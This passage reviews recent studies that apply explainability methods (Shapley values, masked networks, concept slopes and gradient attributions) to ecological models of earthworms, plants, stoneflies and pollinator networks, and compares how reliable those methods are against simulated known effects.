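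Si-moussi, Thuiller and colleagues (2025), in *Digging deeper*, trained one network to predict 77 kinds of earthworm from surveys of 1,346 French sites in the 1960s. When they tested its predictions on 1,126 more recent records, the network found a much larger share of the occurrences than separate models for each species did. SHAP ranked land cover, rainfall extremes and temperature seasonality highest, while total annual rainfall had little influence. The recent records did not test these SHAP values. Annual rainfall may still matter to earthworms, because the model also used rainfall in the wettest month and in particular seasons, which carries much of the same information.

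Calculating a Shapley value requires predictions from incomplete sets of inputs, which most networks cannot make. The usual approximation replaces the missing inputs with values from other sites. Zbinden, van Tiel and colleagues (2025) instead hid random inputs during training, so that one network learned to predict from any subset (*MaskSDM with Shapley values to improve flexibility, robustness, and explainability*). They used 95,104 vegetation plots, 12,738 plant species and 61 variables, plus satellite images.

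To check the masked network's predictions from subsets of the variables, they trained separate networks on some of those subsets. With mean temperature alone, the separate network had an average AUC of 0.822 and the masked network 0.812. An ordinary network, with the missing variables filled in from other plots, reached only 0.610. The masked network is therefore a much better basis for Shapley values, although this test measures how well it predicts, not how important temperature is to plants.

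The values still depend on how the analyst groups the variables. They divide a total of 42.6 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) among the inputs. The 19 climate variables receive more than half of this when scored separately but 22 per cent when scored as one group. Longitude and latitude receive 8 per cent when scored separately and 21 per cent as a group. As in the happiness study, a subject with more variables receives more importance.

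de la Brosse and colleagues avoid the problem of single pixels by scoring recognisable features of the landscape, such as wetlands and roads. For each feature, they take the average signals that example patches produce in one hidden layer and subtract the average for random patches. The difference gives a direction, and they calculate the slope of the prediction along it. The score is the share of sites with the insect where this slope is positive. It is a slope method, but it keeps only the sign.

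The data came from 234 sticky traps in France. The table shows some of the stonefly scores from two convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images, and a transformer, which can also relate distant parts of an image.

| | Small convolutional network | Large convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on test traps | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Wetland | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
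| Woodland | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Hedgerow | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Maize | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Ponds and other surface water | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The three networks give the same direction for 12 of the 15 features. However, 13 of the large network's 15 scores are either 0.90 or 0.10, which would happen if those features all pointed in one direction or its opposite. The scores may therefore reflect a single contrast between natural land and farmed or built land. The result for surface water is odd because stoneflies emerge from water. De la Brosse and colleagues suggest that the drone's sensors detect water poorly, and stress that the technique explains the model rather than the ecology.

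### Testing the new explanations

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes between judging an explanation against the process that generated the data and judging it against the inputs that actually influence the model. Most evaluations do the second. *On Thin Ice* (2025), on conservation monitoring, measures how often the most important pixel falls on the animal, and how often removing the highlighted pixels makes the network miss it. The first measure needs careful interpretation, because if a network recognises animals by their background, a correct explanation will highlight the background.

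*Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test against known answers among these recent ecological studies. Graph neural networks work on data about connections, in this case which insects visit which plants. Anakok and colleagues simulated such data with some variables that raised the number of connections, some that lowered it and some that were noise. The table gives averages over 30 simulations. An AUC of 0.5 means the sizes of the scores separate real effects from noise no better than chance.

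| | Slopes | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case: negative effects with the correct sign (%) | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple case: AUC | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Realistic case: negative effects with the correct sign (%) | 70 | 37 | 37 | 38 |
| Realistic case: AUC | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

In the simple case, where each variable had the same effect everywhere, three of the methods distinguished real effects from noise almost perfectly but gave nearly every negative effect a positive sign. Averaging probably explains this. If a variable is symmetric around zero and has an effect $\beta$, its contribution under gradient times input is $\beta x\,f'(\beta x)$, which has the same average for $\beta$ and $-\beta$. Plain slopes keep the sign, and *Trait mediation explains decadal distributional shifts*, a 2025 study of insects,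 avoids the problem by fitting a line to the SHAP values against the variable's own values and taking the direction of the effect from its slope.

The realistic simulation imitated Spipoll, a French citizen-science project with around 500,000 recorded insect visits to flowers, and let the effects differ among 83 plants. In this simulation, all four methods were little or no better than chance at separating real effects from noise. Anakok and colleagues also applied the methods to the real Spipoll data and report that land use may influence the network of visits. The estimates partly changed when they accounted for differences in how volunteers sampled. Given the simulation results, the land-use effects need support from other evidence.
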